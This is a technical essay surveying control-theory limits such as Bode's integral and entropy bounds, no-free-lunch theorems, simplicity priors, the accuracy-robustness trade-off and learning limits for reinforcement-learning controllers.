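| Value of the total | Fixed by the unstable open-loop poles | Fixed by the error rate of guessing |

An engineer may care more about some frequencies than others, but this doesn't change the average of log |S|. In learning, the corresponding weights are the probabilities of different problems, and changing them can change a learner's average error. In the example with three unseen inputs, suppose the labeling 000 has probability 1/2 and the other seven are equally likely. A learner that guesses 000 then makes 0.86 errors on average, and one that guesses 111 makes 2.14.

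No-free-lunch theorems assume that seen labels carry no information about unseen ones. Unlike causality, this is only an assumption about the world, and data with any pattern violate it.

### Does the uniform average mean anything?

Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) argued that Schaffer's law is trivial, because if both labels of an unseen input are equally likely, any guess is wrong half the time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote them as calling the uniform distribution "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, make the same point with the colour of the sky. Under a uniform prior, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

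Some non-uniform priors also give every learner the same average. Suppose three inputs can only be labeled 000 or 111, with equal probability. Every guess still makes 1.5 errors on average. But a learner that trains on one of the inputs can infer the labels of the other two. Rao and colleagues showed that the conservation law holds only if the prior has a certain symmetry.

In his 2020 defence, Wolpert treats the uniform prior as a tool for comparing algorithms and denies that the theorems are an argument for adopting it. An algorithm's expected performance is its average performance over all functions, weighted by each function's probability. The algorithm therefore does well only if it suits the actual probabilities, and knowing that these aren't uniform doesn't show which algorithm suits them. Wolpert also averages over all possible priors and again finds that every algorithm does equally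 well. This follows from the result for the uniform prior, because the average of all priors is uniform.

Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, in which a scientist holds back part of the data and picks the method that best predicts it. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that predicts it worst. By the theorem, both procedures have the same average error on unseen inputs, so preferring cross-validation requires an assumption about the world. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct cases where anti-cross-validation wins. He also notes that algorithms with equal averages can still differ. In search, one algorithm may beat another by a given margin on some function, while the other never beats it by that margin on any function. He speculates that such asymmetries could justify cross-validation.

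Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over priors only moves the problem up a level, since someone then has to justify the uniform weights on priors. In their view, Wolpert has to defend the uniform distribution if he wants to conclude that all algorithms are equivalent. They also question whether it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to learning problems at all.

### Priors that favour simple patterns

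Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform prior with one that favours simplicity. They measure the complexity of a string of labels by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million ones, but the shortest program that prints the record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about a million bits long. The Solomonoff prior gives each string a weight that roughly halves with each additional bit in its shortest program.

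Under this prior, some learner does better than chance if the number of unseen inputs is fixed and the total number of inputs is large enough. The proof uses a learner that guesses 1 everywhere if all training labels are 1, and otherwise uses whichever constant guess does no worse than chance on average. This learner beats chance because the prior gives the all-ones labeling a weight that doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows, while the weight of labelings with a few zeros among the unseen inputs becomes negligible. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it doesn't establish how large the advantage is.

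They also study a learner that picks the simplest labeling consistent with the training data. Suppose the inputs are the 16 four-digit binary numbers and the label is the first digit. If the training data are the eight numbers that begin with 0, the simplest labeling is 0 everywhere, and the learner gets all eight remaining inputs wrong. With randomly chosen training inputs, it will probably find the right rule. A simplicity prior therefore isn't enough without suitable data.

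Wolpert replies that this approach assumes a particular prior and so is consistent with his theorem. The prior also depends on the programming language. Any pattern has a short program in some language, so choosing the language means choosing which patterns to favour. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises this objection to explanations of neural networks that appeal to simplicity, and says there is no known theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to good generalization.

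*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a guarantee for a learner that chooses the shortest description consistent with its data, in a language fixed in advance. If the target has a description of k bits, a number of random examples proportional to k/ε is enough for an error rate of ε on new inputs from the same distribution. By the standard counting argument, about 7,400 examples suffice for a 100-bit target, an error rate of 1 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, however many possible inputs there are. But the guarantee is useful only if the target has a short description in the chosen language.

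### Results without a uniform prior

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker version of the theorem, in which every learner that uses only data fails in some situation where another learner succeeds. A textbook theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) has this form. If a learner sees at most half of the inputs, some target gives it an expected error of at least one quarter over all inputs, although another learner makes no errors on that target. The bound follows from a uniform average over targets. At least half of the inputs are unseen, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its average error is at least one quarter and at least one target must give an error that large.

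*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) uses a generalized form of this theorem to prove that certain failures of language models can occur with any training algorithm. As the title indicates, these failures can still be rare, since proving that they can occur doesn't determine how often they do.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms need a model as well as data. The model is a set of candidate rules or a prior, which the user supplies for each task. Learning theory can then justify the algorithm relative to that model. For example, if the candidate rules are few compared with the number of examples, the rule that fits the training data best will do nearly as well on new data. This is a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite without assuming anything about the universe as a whole.

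The choice of model still needs a justification. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic in which 19 counts as 0. Suppose the learner sees f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these values, but f(0) is 0 under the first and 9 under the second. The first function belongs to a class of 361 straight lines, and the second to a class of 361 cubics that share the terms x³ − 4x². Because the classes have the same size, they have the same theoretical protection against overfitting (doing much better on the training data than on new data), but learning theory doesn't determine which class contains a good approximation to the truth.

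Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, removes the prior. His learners predict an infinite binary sequence one digit at a time and succeed if they eventually stop making errors. Every learner succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, because once the errors stop, the learner's own rule determines all remaining digits. Each finite beginning therefore has only one continuation that the learner predicts without further error. If success allows errors whose long-run frequency is zero, each learner succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these still form a "meagre" set, which topologists treat as negligibly small.

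These results rule out a best learner, but some learners are still better than others. If a learner fails on some sequence, a new learner can predict that sequence until the data deviate from it, then switch to the old learner's rule. The new learner succeeds on every sequence the old one did, and also on this one. Belot's setting therefore allows improvement without a corresponding loss, which a conservation law would forbid.

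### Do neural networks prefer simple data?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are mostly simple and that neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. They first used an ordinary compression program to test the data. It shrank a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, compared with 836.7 after shuffling, and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, compared with 9.69 after shuffling. Uniformly random data would hardly compress.

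Goldblum and colleagues also proved a no-free-lunch theorem based on compression. If the labels are random, a classifier can predict its own training labels better than chance only to the extent that its description contains information about them. With a million random binary labels, a classifier that takes 100,000 bits to describe can save at most about a tenth of a bit per label. But on most of the real tabular datasets they tried, a trained network together with the corrections to its predictions took far fewer bits to describe than the labels themselves.

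To test whether this preference depends on the field, they turned rows of tables, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into small images with one pixel per entry. They trained a convolutional network, a type designed for photographs, to classify these images. Neighbouring pixels in them have no special relationship, so the network's built-in assumptions were wrong. It still predicted well, and a bound on its test error, calculated only from its compressed size and training error, was close to the actual value.

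Two further experiments used language models. To test GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas containing addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives a sequence that starts 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest formula that generates it, up to a size of seven, and cut every sequence to 30 digits. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than the much smaller versions did.

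GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, so the other experiment used untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters. Each network produced one sequence of ten binary digits, and a sequence's complexity was the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated. Only two of the 1,024 possible sequences, all zeros and all ones, have a complexity of one. The untrained networks produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained networks showed a stronger preference. A second test compared 100,000 sequences of 100 digits from each kind of network with the same number from a uniform distribution. Both kinds of network produced simpler sequences on average than the uniform distribution did.

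The experiments with tables are the most direct evidence that one learner can suit unrelated problems. The GPT-2 result shows that the model is biased before training, but mainly towards repetition, a narrow kind of simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind GPT models, fail on some simple problems with recursive structure, so their bias doesn't match Kolmogorov complexity exactly.

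They calculate that cross-validation can choose among 100 million candidate models using 20,000 examples with little risk of overfitting. With 99 per cent confidence, the chosen model's error on new data exceeds its validation error by less than 3.4 percentage points, although their formula gives 2.4. This holds for new data from the same source, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the candidates is good.

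### Learning which patterns to expect

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the evidence for a simplicity bias but ask what simplicity is measured against, and why simple patterns should continue. Past success can't answer these questions, because learning which problems to expect is itself a learning problem. If each target function counts as one data point, the original proof applies again. After any number of past problems, every possible next function is consistent with equally many of the remaining possibilities.

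They compare this to evolution in a large population where each creature computes some function f on the numbers 0 to 18 and survives the day only if f(x) = x for that day's input x. If the initial population is a uniform sample of all functions, then after three days of selection only one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives a new input on the fourth, which is no better than chance. Selection produces useful predictions only if the initial population already favours some functions over others. They suggest that in nature, molecules that assemble into simple computing machines could supply such a bias.

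Neural networks have a similar starting bias. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. Whether this extends to a preference for all short programs is still open.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a guarantee relative to other predictors. Their starting point is Solomonoff induction, which runs all programs as predictors and gives shorter ones more weight, so a 100-bit program has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The combined predictor's total loss then exceeds that program's loss by at most about 100 bits, however long the data continue. The researchers add access to background information, such as everything on the internet, and prove that a rival can then do better only to the extent that its code contains further information about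 the data, up to a constant. This holds for every data sequence without a prior over problems, but it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, since all the rivals may be bad too. No computer can carry out the method exactly, and any predictor that a computer can run may fall arbitrarily far behind one that makes the opposite predictions.

### What is conserved

A result closely related to Schaffer's law holds for every prior. If each error is recorded as 1 and each correct guess as 0, anyone who knows the learner's rule, the training data and this error pattern can work out all the labels one by one. So for any learner, each labeling corresponds to exactly one error pattern. This correspondence is the discrete counterpart of the volume-preserving map in the entropy proof for controllers.

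Given the training data, the errors therefore have the same entropy as the unseen labels. Entropy here is Shannon's measure for discrete quantities, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. Under the uniform prior, each label has one bit of entropy, so each error must too, and the learner is wrong exactly half the time. If the labels average only 0.5 bits each, the lowest possible error rate is 11 per cent. If the training data determine the remaining labels, the minimum is zero.

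For a structured world, the conserved entropy thus gives only a lower bound on the error rate, and a learner's actual rate can be far higher. For example, a learner that gets every label wrong has a perfectly predictable error pattern, so the pattern's entropy is zero. Reversing the learner's guesses removes all its errors in that world.

Under the uniform average, this improvement is offset because the reversed learner now fails on the opposite labeling. But if the world never produces that labeling, the failure never occurs. With 100 unseen inputs and binary labels, the average covers about 10³⁰ labelings, nearly all of which look random. Bode's integral, by contrast, constrains each loop individually. A comparable limit on a learner in one world would have to come from conflicts within its actual task, such as a possible trade-off between accuracy and resistance to deliberately altered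 inputs.

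## The premises a transfer to learning agents would need

To argue that a limit on controllers also applies to a learning agent, one has to show that the agent meets the premises of the proof. The table lists seven premises and the results that need them.

| Premise | Results that need it | What an agent can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A delay between observing and acting | Bode's integral, entropy inequality | Cancel a disturbance as it arrives |
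| A closed boundary on information | Entropy inequality, data-rate theorem | Lower the limit by up to one bit for each bit from outside |
| A disturbance that adds to the output | Bode's integral, entropy inequality, S + T = I | Weaken the disturbance on its way in |
| A disturbance process that actions do not alter | Entropy inequality, floors on error size | Make the disturbance itself more predictable |
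| A finite entropy rate | Entropy inequality, floors on error size | Possibly remove the disturbance completely |
| A fixed plant | Unstable-pole terms, data-rate theorem, Shamma's theorem | Make the plant easier to control |
| Performance in log or entropy units | Bode's integral, entropy inequality | Improve its score while the log total stays the same |

The table omits linearity because only the frequency identity needs it, to define S. *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems* extends the identity to loops with infinitely many unstable poles, but these loops still have a transfer function. The entropy inequality needs no transfer function, so it applies to neural networks as well as linear filters.

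The delay premise takes a different form in continuous time, where the identity is

∫ ln |S|² dω = 4π Σ Re pᵢ − 2π lim sL(s),

with the limit taken as s goes to infinity. The last term is zero if L falls off faster than 1/s. For L(s) = K/s it is not, and the integral equals −2πK. The gain |S| is then ω/√(ω² + K²), which is below 1 at every frequency, so this loop has no waterbed effect. Real hardware adds further lag, which restores it.

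To limit the information available to the controller, Martins and colleagues assume that the disturbance's innovations, the plant's initial state and the noise in the preview channel are independent of each other, and that the controller doesn't know the initial state exactly. To apply these assumptions to a learning agent, one would have to check every source of information it has, including its training data, memory and any outside connection.

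The disturbance process may depend on what the agent does. Suppose a delivery robot can take a rough road, where the bumps have a standard deviation of 1, or a smooth road, where they have a standard deviation of 1/4. The inequality h(e) ≥ h(d) holds on both roads, but h(d) is two bits lower on the smooth one. The theorem limits how well the robot can do on a given road, but not how much it can gain by choosing a better road.

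Many agents receive discrete data, such as text, for which differential entropy is minus infinity. A version of the inequality still holds for Shannon's discrete entropy H, because subtracting a known correction from two different disturbances always leaves two different errors. But H doesn't depend on how large the errors are. An error that is equally likely to be +0.001 or −0.001 has one bit of entropy, and so does an error that is equally likely to be +1,000 or −1,000.

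The entropy inequality allows the plant to change at every step, but the terms for unstable poles assume that the agent can't choose the plant. Someone balancing a stick can choose one twice as long, which divides its unstable pole by √2 and reduces the information rate needed for balance by 29 per cent.

The last premise concerns how performance is measured. The loops L(z) = 2/(z − 2) and L(z) = 1.5/(z − 2) both have an average log gain of one bit, but their average squared gains are 5 and 4. Under a memoryless disturbance, an agent can therefore reduce its mean squared error by 20 per cent by switching from the first loop to the second, while Bode's integral stays the same.

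### When an agent can weaken the disturbance

Without additivity, the entropy proof still works if the disturbance enters through an invertible function. Let

e(k) = g(d(k), Eₖ, w),

where Eₖ is the list of past errors and w is everything else random in the loop, as before. For any fixed past, g must be a smooth, invertible function of d(k).

1. Where g stretches a small interval of disturbances by a factor |∂g/∂d|, it lowers the probability density by the same factor. So h(e(k) | Eₖ, w) = h(d(k) | Eₖ, w) + E log₂ |∂g/∂d|.
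2. Because g is invertible, the past errors and the past disturbances still determine each other once w is known, so the rest of the additive proof carries over.
3. Over n steps, this gives h(Eₙ) = h(Dₙ) + Σ E log₂ |∂g/∂d| + I(Eₙ; w).

For the entropy rates, it follows as before that

h(e) ≥ h(d) + the long-run average of E log₂ |∂g/∂d|.

If the disturbance adds to the output, the derivative is 1 and the extra term is zero. The ship that turns its bow into the waves is the special case in which g scales the disturbance.

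For example, suppose a robot holds a sheet of paper steady near an open window, and the gusts are memoryless Gaussian noise of variance 1. If the robot can only feel gusts and push back, it can't reduce the error variance below 1. If it can also close the window until only 1/8 of each gust gets in, it still can't predict the gusts, but the derivative is 1/8, the entropy limit falls by three bits, and the error variance falls to 1/64.

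A limit remains if the window can close only partway, but that limit depends on how the window is constructed. If the window closes completely, the derivative is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the inequality sets no limit.

The extra term depends only on how far the window is closed, not on when. Suppose the gusts have a standard deviation of 2 by day and 1/2 at night, and the room needs fresh air half the time. Closing the window to 1/8 either by day or at night lowers the entropy limit by 1.5 bits on average, but the average error variance is 0.16 if it is closed by day and 2.0 if it is closed at night.

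If g isn't invertible, the formula can fail. A rectifier that turns negative values into positive ones has a slope of 1 or −1, so the extra term is zero. But it removes the sign of a Gaussian disturbance, which lowers the entropy by one bit.

Whether an agent violates additivity or alters the disturbance process can depend on where one measures the disturbance. If d is the wind outdoors, the window changes g. If d is the draught that reaches the paper, it adds to the output as the theorem requires, but the robot's actions change the draught's distribution. In both cases, h(e) can fall below the entropy rate of the wind outdoors.

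### Feedback and information in general state spaces

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published a bound that does not require an additive disturbance. A system starts in a random state X, a controller chooses an action C, and the system moves to a state X′. The goal is to make the final state less uncertain. An open-loop controller acts without observing X, while a closed-loop controller bases its action on a measurement. The bound is

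H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction any single action can achieve without a measurement. Each bit of information about the state can therefore reduce the final entropy by at most one further bit. The states can come from any listable set, such as board positions or computer files. Touchette and Lloyd cover continuous states by dividing the state space into small cells.

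Touchette and Lloyd later gave a short proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Once the controller has chosen an action c, it acts as an open-loop controller on a system that starts from the narrower distribution of X given c. The action can lower the entropy of that distribution by at most ΔH_open, so on average H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_open. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C). Combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

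The proof works only if ΔH_open is the maximum over all possible starting distributions. Suppose there are four equally likely states. Action A moves state 2 to state 1 and leaves the others alone. Action B moves states 3 and 4 to state 1, state 1 to state 3, and state 2 to state 4. Without a measurement, either action lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. With a one-bit measurement of whether the state is in the first pair or the second, the controller can always bring the system to state 1, using A for the first pair and B for the second. This removes 2 bits, more than the 1.5 calculated from the actual starting distribution (0.5 without measurement plus 1 from the measurement). The maximum is reached when the system is equally likely to start in state 1 or 2, where action A removes 1 bit. ΔH_open is therefore 1 bit, and the bound is exactly 2.

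Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a single bit that the controller can leave alone or flip. Neither action reduces uncertainty by itself, so ΔH_open is zero. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the measurement provides 0.53 bits of information and the controller removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty. If the bit is 1 only 20 per cent of the time, the measurement provides 0.36 bits, but the controller removes only 0.25 using the same rule.

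They also simulated the logistic map, which takes a state x to rx(1 − x) and is chaotic for many values of r. The controller adjusted r slightly to keep the state near an unstable point. At one such point, uncertainty grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so the state should spread over an interval at least 1.5 times as wide as the sensor's resolution. The simulated spread came close to this minimum when the sensor rounded its readings, but was clearly larger when the sensor had Gaussian noise.

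In their first paper, they call feedback "essentially a zero sum game", but the theorem only sets an upper limit on what a bit can do, so a controller that wastes its information can improve without any loss elsewhere. The bound also sets no useful limit if the agent has an action that resets the system, since ΔH_open is then as large as the entropy itself. In the window example, closing the window counts towards ΔH_open because it works without any information about the gust.

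The bound also covers only a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps "very weak". It guarantees only that some strategy stays within the summed bound, and others may exceed it because the sum leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the present action. For repeated control, Touchette and Lloyd propose conditioning every term on the history of past actions, so that only new information counts at each step. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) recounts how Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to convex cost functions.

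### Requisite variety and the information in a policy

The bound is closely related to a much older principle, the law of requisite variety. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby argued that a regulator needs at least as much variety in its responses as it has to remove from the disturbances. Suppose a disturbance is a whole number from 0 to 5, and the regulator can subtract either 0 or 3. It can reduce the six possible outcomes to three by subtracting 3 from 3, 4 and 5, but with only two responses it can't reduce them further.

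Ashby's law assumes that, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, this makes ΔH_open zero, and the entropy of the outcome is at least H(D) − I(D; R), where D is the disturbance and R the response. A regulator with a thousand responses can therefore remove at most one bit if its sensor distinguishes only two conditions. In a control loop with a delay and no preview, the correction carries no information about the new part of the disturbance, so the same argument gives h(e) ≥ h(d).

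*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) concerns information about the environment's rules instead of its current state. In an environment with n states and m actions, a policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, learning which policy is optimal gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about those probabilities. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits.

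The proof uses symmetry. Swapping the action labels turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and ties have probability zero. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in all states, whether the agent maximizes a discounted sum, a finite sum (with minor conditions) or a long-run average.

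Harwood and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier bound on entropy reduction over a single time step. Their result covers many steps and general rewards, but it doesn't quantify how performance changes with information. It applies only to optimal, deterministic policies without memory, in environments that the agent observes completely. They leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must contain. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the result depends on the prior. The prior can be non-uniform, but it must treat all actions alike. If one action is known beforehand to be best in every state, the optimal policy supplies no information.

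### Accuracy and adversarial robustness

Machine learning has a possible waterbed effect in the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, even when a person would hardly notice the changes. Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary examples that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each one. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on such altered examples, often raises robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy.

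Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness and accuracy conflict for a distribution they constructed. The label is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time. Many others are Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean that has the same sign as the label. With 10,000 of these weak features and means of 0.03 times the label, the sign of their average matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse all these means, and the same rule is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time.

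No other classifier can avoid the conflict. After the attack, 95 per cent of examples have a correct first feature and weak features that point to the wrong label. They look exactly like the 5 per cent of unaltered examples in the opposite class whose first feature is misleading. A classifier that labels the altered examples correctly must therefore mislabel these unaltered ones. Since 95 is 19 times 5, a classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered examples has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, while one that uses only the first feature gets 95 per cent on both.

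This theorem holds for any architecture and any amount of data, but only for this distribution and a sufficiently strong attacker. If the attacker can shift each feature by only 0.015, averaging the weak features still gives a robust accuracy of about 93 per cent. If the first feature is always correct, a classifier can be perfect on both measures.

Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, examined real image datasets and found that different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If images from different classes always differ by more than twice the permitted change, an altered image remains closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier can be accurate and robust by picking the nearest class. They concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". They acknowledge that their measurements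 don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, since images from different classes may occasionally be closer than any in the test sets. Even if a suitable classifier exists, a training method may not be able to find it from limited data.

The disagreement has continued. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still calls the trade-off "fundamental", citing exact results for linear models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a change in the features a classifier may use, since those features must remain predictive after the attack. By contrast, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a training method that improves accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

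Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study classifiers of unlimited complexity, comparing the most robust one with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on ordinary data. If the attacker can move an example by a distance ε, the two decision boundaries differ by at most a constant times ε when the Bayes boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε when it has corners. The loss of accuracy from robustness, measured by this difference, therefore shrinks to zero as ε does.

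This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the constant depends on the distribution and its dimension, and a small shift in the boundary can change the labels of many examples. Morris and colleagues say that theorem is about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. Their own guarantee for finite data needs a number of examples that grows like ε^{−Cd}, where d is the dimension and C is between 1.5 and 3. With ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, this is at least 10¹⁵ examples, so the guarantee doesn't apply in practice to image networks, whose inputs have thousands of dimensions.

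The training data can also change the direction of the effect. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when there were more. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) models what happens when hard examples, whose useful signal is weaker than the attack, are added to the training data. In this model, adding them raises standard accuracy and lowers robust accuracy on hard test examples, and lowers both on test examples with a stronger signal.

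Accuracy and robustness thus conflict in some settings, but how they conflict depends on the data distribution, the attacker and the training data. Present evidence suggests that the two trade off on real images and that better methods can improve the trade-off.

### Tests for a conservation law

A researcher who suspects a conservation law in a learning system should define the conserved total before training the models that will test it, because it is easy to find a total that fits afterwards. Suppose one model has a standard accuracy of 95 per cent and a robust accuracy of 50 per cent, and another has 90 and 60. Twice the standard accuracy plus the robust accuracy is 240 for both, but some weighted sum would be equal for any two such models. A third model with 92 and 60 has a total of 244, which refutes this law.

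The total must also stay the same when the architecture, the training data and the amount of computation change. The comparison should include badly trained models, just as Bode's integral covers badly tuned loops. If bad models do worse on both goals, the researcher has found at most a limit on the best models. If a larger dataset or a new method improves both goals for the best models, even that limit holds only for the earlier data and methods.

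Finally, the trade-off must be measurable, so that the size of a gain predicts the size of the loss. A loss that only tends to accompany a gain could be a side effect of one training method. The table applies these tests to five results.

| Result | Total defined in advance | Same total for every design | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bode's integral | Average log gain | Yes, for stable linear loops with a delay and the same unstable open-loop poles | One bit of gain for one bit of loss, over equal widths of the band |
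| No-free-lunch theorem | Errors summed over all targets | Yes, under a uniform prior | One error for one error |
| Touchette and Lloyd's bound | None; an upper limit on entropy reduction | No | At most one bit of reduction per bit of information |
| Tsipras and colleagues' distribution | None; an upper limit on robust accuracy | No | Above 95 per cent standard accuracy, each further point lowers the limit by 19 points |
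| Accuracy and robustness on real images | None established | No | Varies with data and method |

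## Reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent adjusts its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, to collect more reward. The policy is a causal controller, so the limit h(e) ≥ h(d) applies to it directly when disturbances add to the output and corrections arrive at least one step late. As with adaptive controllers, the limit still applies if the agent keeps learning while it acts.

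For a linear plant, *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* multiplies the lower bounds on error size by the magnitude of each unstable eigenvalue. With one such eigenvalue, at 2, and memoryless Gaussian noise of variance 1, the loop L(z) = 1.5/(z − 2) already has the lowest possible error variance, so training cannot reduce the variance further. The loop's average absolute error is 1.60 and the lower bound is 1.52, so a trained policy could reduce that error by at most 5 per cent.

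### Trained weights as side information

Training can help against the disturbance itself if the weights contain information about the disturbances that the agent is about to meet. Let W be the weights at the start of an episode of n steps, and let w again be everything else random in the loop, independent of W and the disturbances. Adding W to the conditions in the entropy proof gives

h(Eₙ) ≥ h(Eₙ | W, w) = h(Dₙ | W) = h(Dₙ) − I(W; Dₙ).

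The first equality follows as in the original proof, with W held fixed along with w. If the weights take up N bits of memory, I(W; Dₙ) is at most N. Stored knowledge can therefore lower the total entropy of the errors by at most N bits, or N/n bits per step. This per-step contribution vanishes over a long run, unlike that of a preview channel, which supplies new bits at every step.

In a short episode, the advantage of having trained with the same load can be large. Suppose a drone carries an unbalanced load that adds a constant disturbance b to memoryless gusts of variance 1. Across loads, b is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. A policy that has trained with this particular load can cancel b from the start, while any other policy has to estimate b from past errors.

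| Length of episode | Value of knowing b, total bits | Bits per step | Extra error variance without it, average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3.3 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 5.0 | 0.50 | 10.3 |
| 10,000 steps | 10.0 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

Almost all of the extra variance comes from the first step. If the drone can crash on that step, the long-run average is a poor measure of how much the training helped.

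A network's size is a poor guide to how much it can gain. A million weights of 16 bits each make N equal to 16 million, so for an episode of 1,000 steps the N-bit bound allows a reduction of 16,000 bits per step, which is no constraint. The mutual information I(W; Dₙ), which gives a tighter bound, is zero if the disturbances are fresh draws from a fixed distribution.

Weights can also contain knowledge of the plant, such as whether pushing a lever moves the machine left or right. This knowledge doesn't appear in the inequality because it isn't information about the disturbance, but an agent without it may be unable to stabilize the machine. Learning theorists have studied how much data an agent needs to acquire this knowledge, mainly for linear plants.

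### Policy gradients near the limits of control

The usual test problem is the linear-quadratic regulator. The plant is x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k), where w is now Gaussian noise, and the cost is the average of a weighted sum of squared states and squared actions. An engineer who knows A and B can calculate the best feedback rule u = Kx. A policy-gradient method doesn't require A and B. It estimates from data how the cost changes with K, moves K in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats.

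Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022), in *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?*, derived a lower bound on the error of any such estimate. The learner may run N experiments of T steps each and choose its inputs freely, within a limit β on their average energy. The proof compares two plants:

1. Let K be the best gain for the plant (A, B). The second plant is (A − ΔK, B + Δ), where Δ is a small matrix.
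2. Under u = Kx, both plants behave identically, because the two changes cancel. Only inputs that depart from this rule reveal which plant is present.
3. The gradient at K is zero for the first plant but generally not for the second. An estimator that can't tell the plants apart must be wrong about at least one of them.

The bound grows as the loop gets close to instability, which happens when the input has little influence on an unstable or barely stable state. For a plant with one state, x(k+1) = x(k) + bu(k) + w(k), with β, both cost weights and the noise variance set to 1, reducing b from 1 to 0.1 raises the bound about 42-fold. Since the error falls with the square root of the amount of data, offsetting that increase takes about 1,750 times as much data. This calculation uses the state's variance under the best controller, so it applies directly only to experiments that keep the variance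 about that small.

Ziemann and colleagues simulated this plant in runs of 100 steps. One estimator fitted a model to a single run and calculated the gradient from that model. The other compared the costs of slightly different gains over batches of 100 runs, using 10,000 runs in all. Both estimators' errors grew sharply as b approached zero.

They also found a family of stable plants for which the bound grows like 4ᵈ, where d is the number of states, so each additional state requires 16 times as much data for the same accuracy. These plants have no unstable poles, so Bode's integral is zero for every stable linear controller, and the difficulty must have another source. The states form a chain in which each feeds twice its value into the next, so small inputs have large effects further along.

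### Plants that are exponentially hard to learn

In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) proved lower bounds for all algorithms, not just the type for which a noisy gradient is a problem. Their results depend on the controllability index κ, the number of steps the inputs need to reach every state. The index is small for a machine with a motor on each joint and large for one that moves a long chain of parts from one end.

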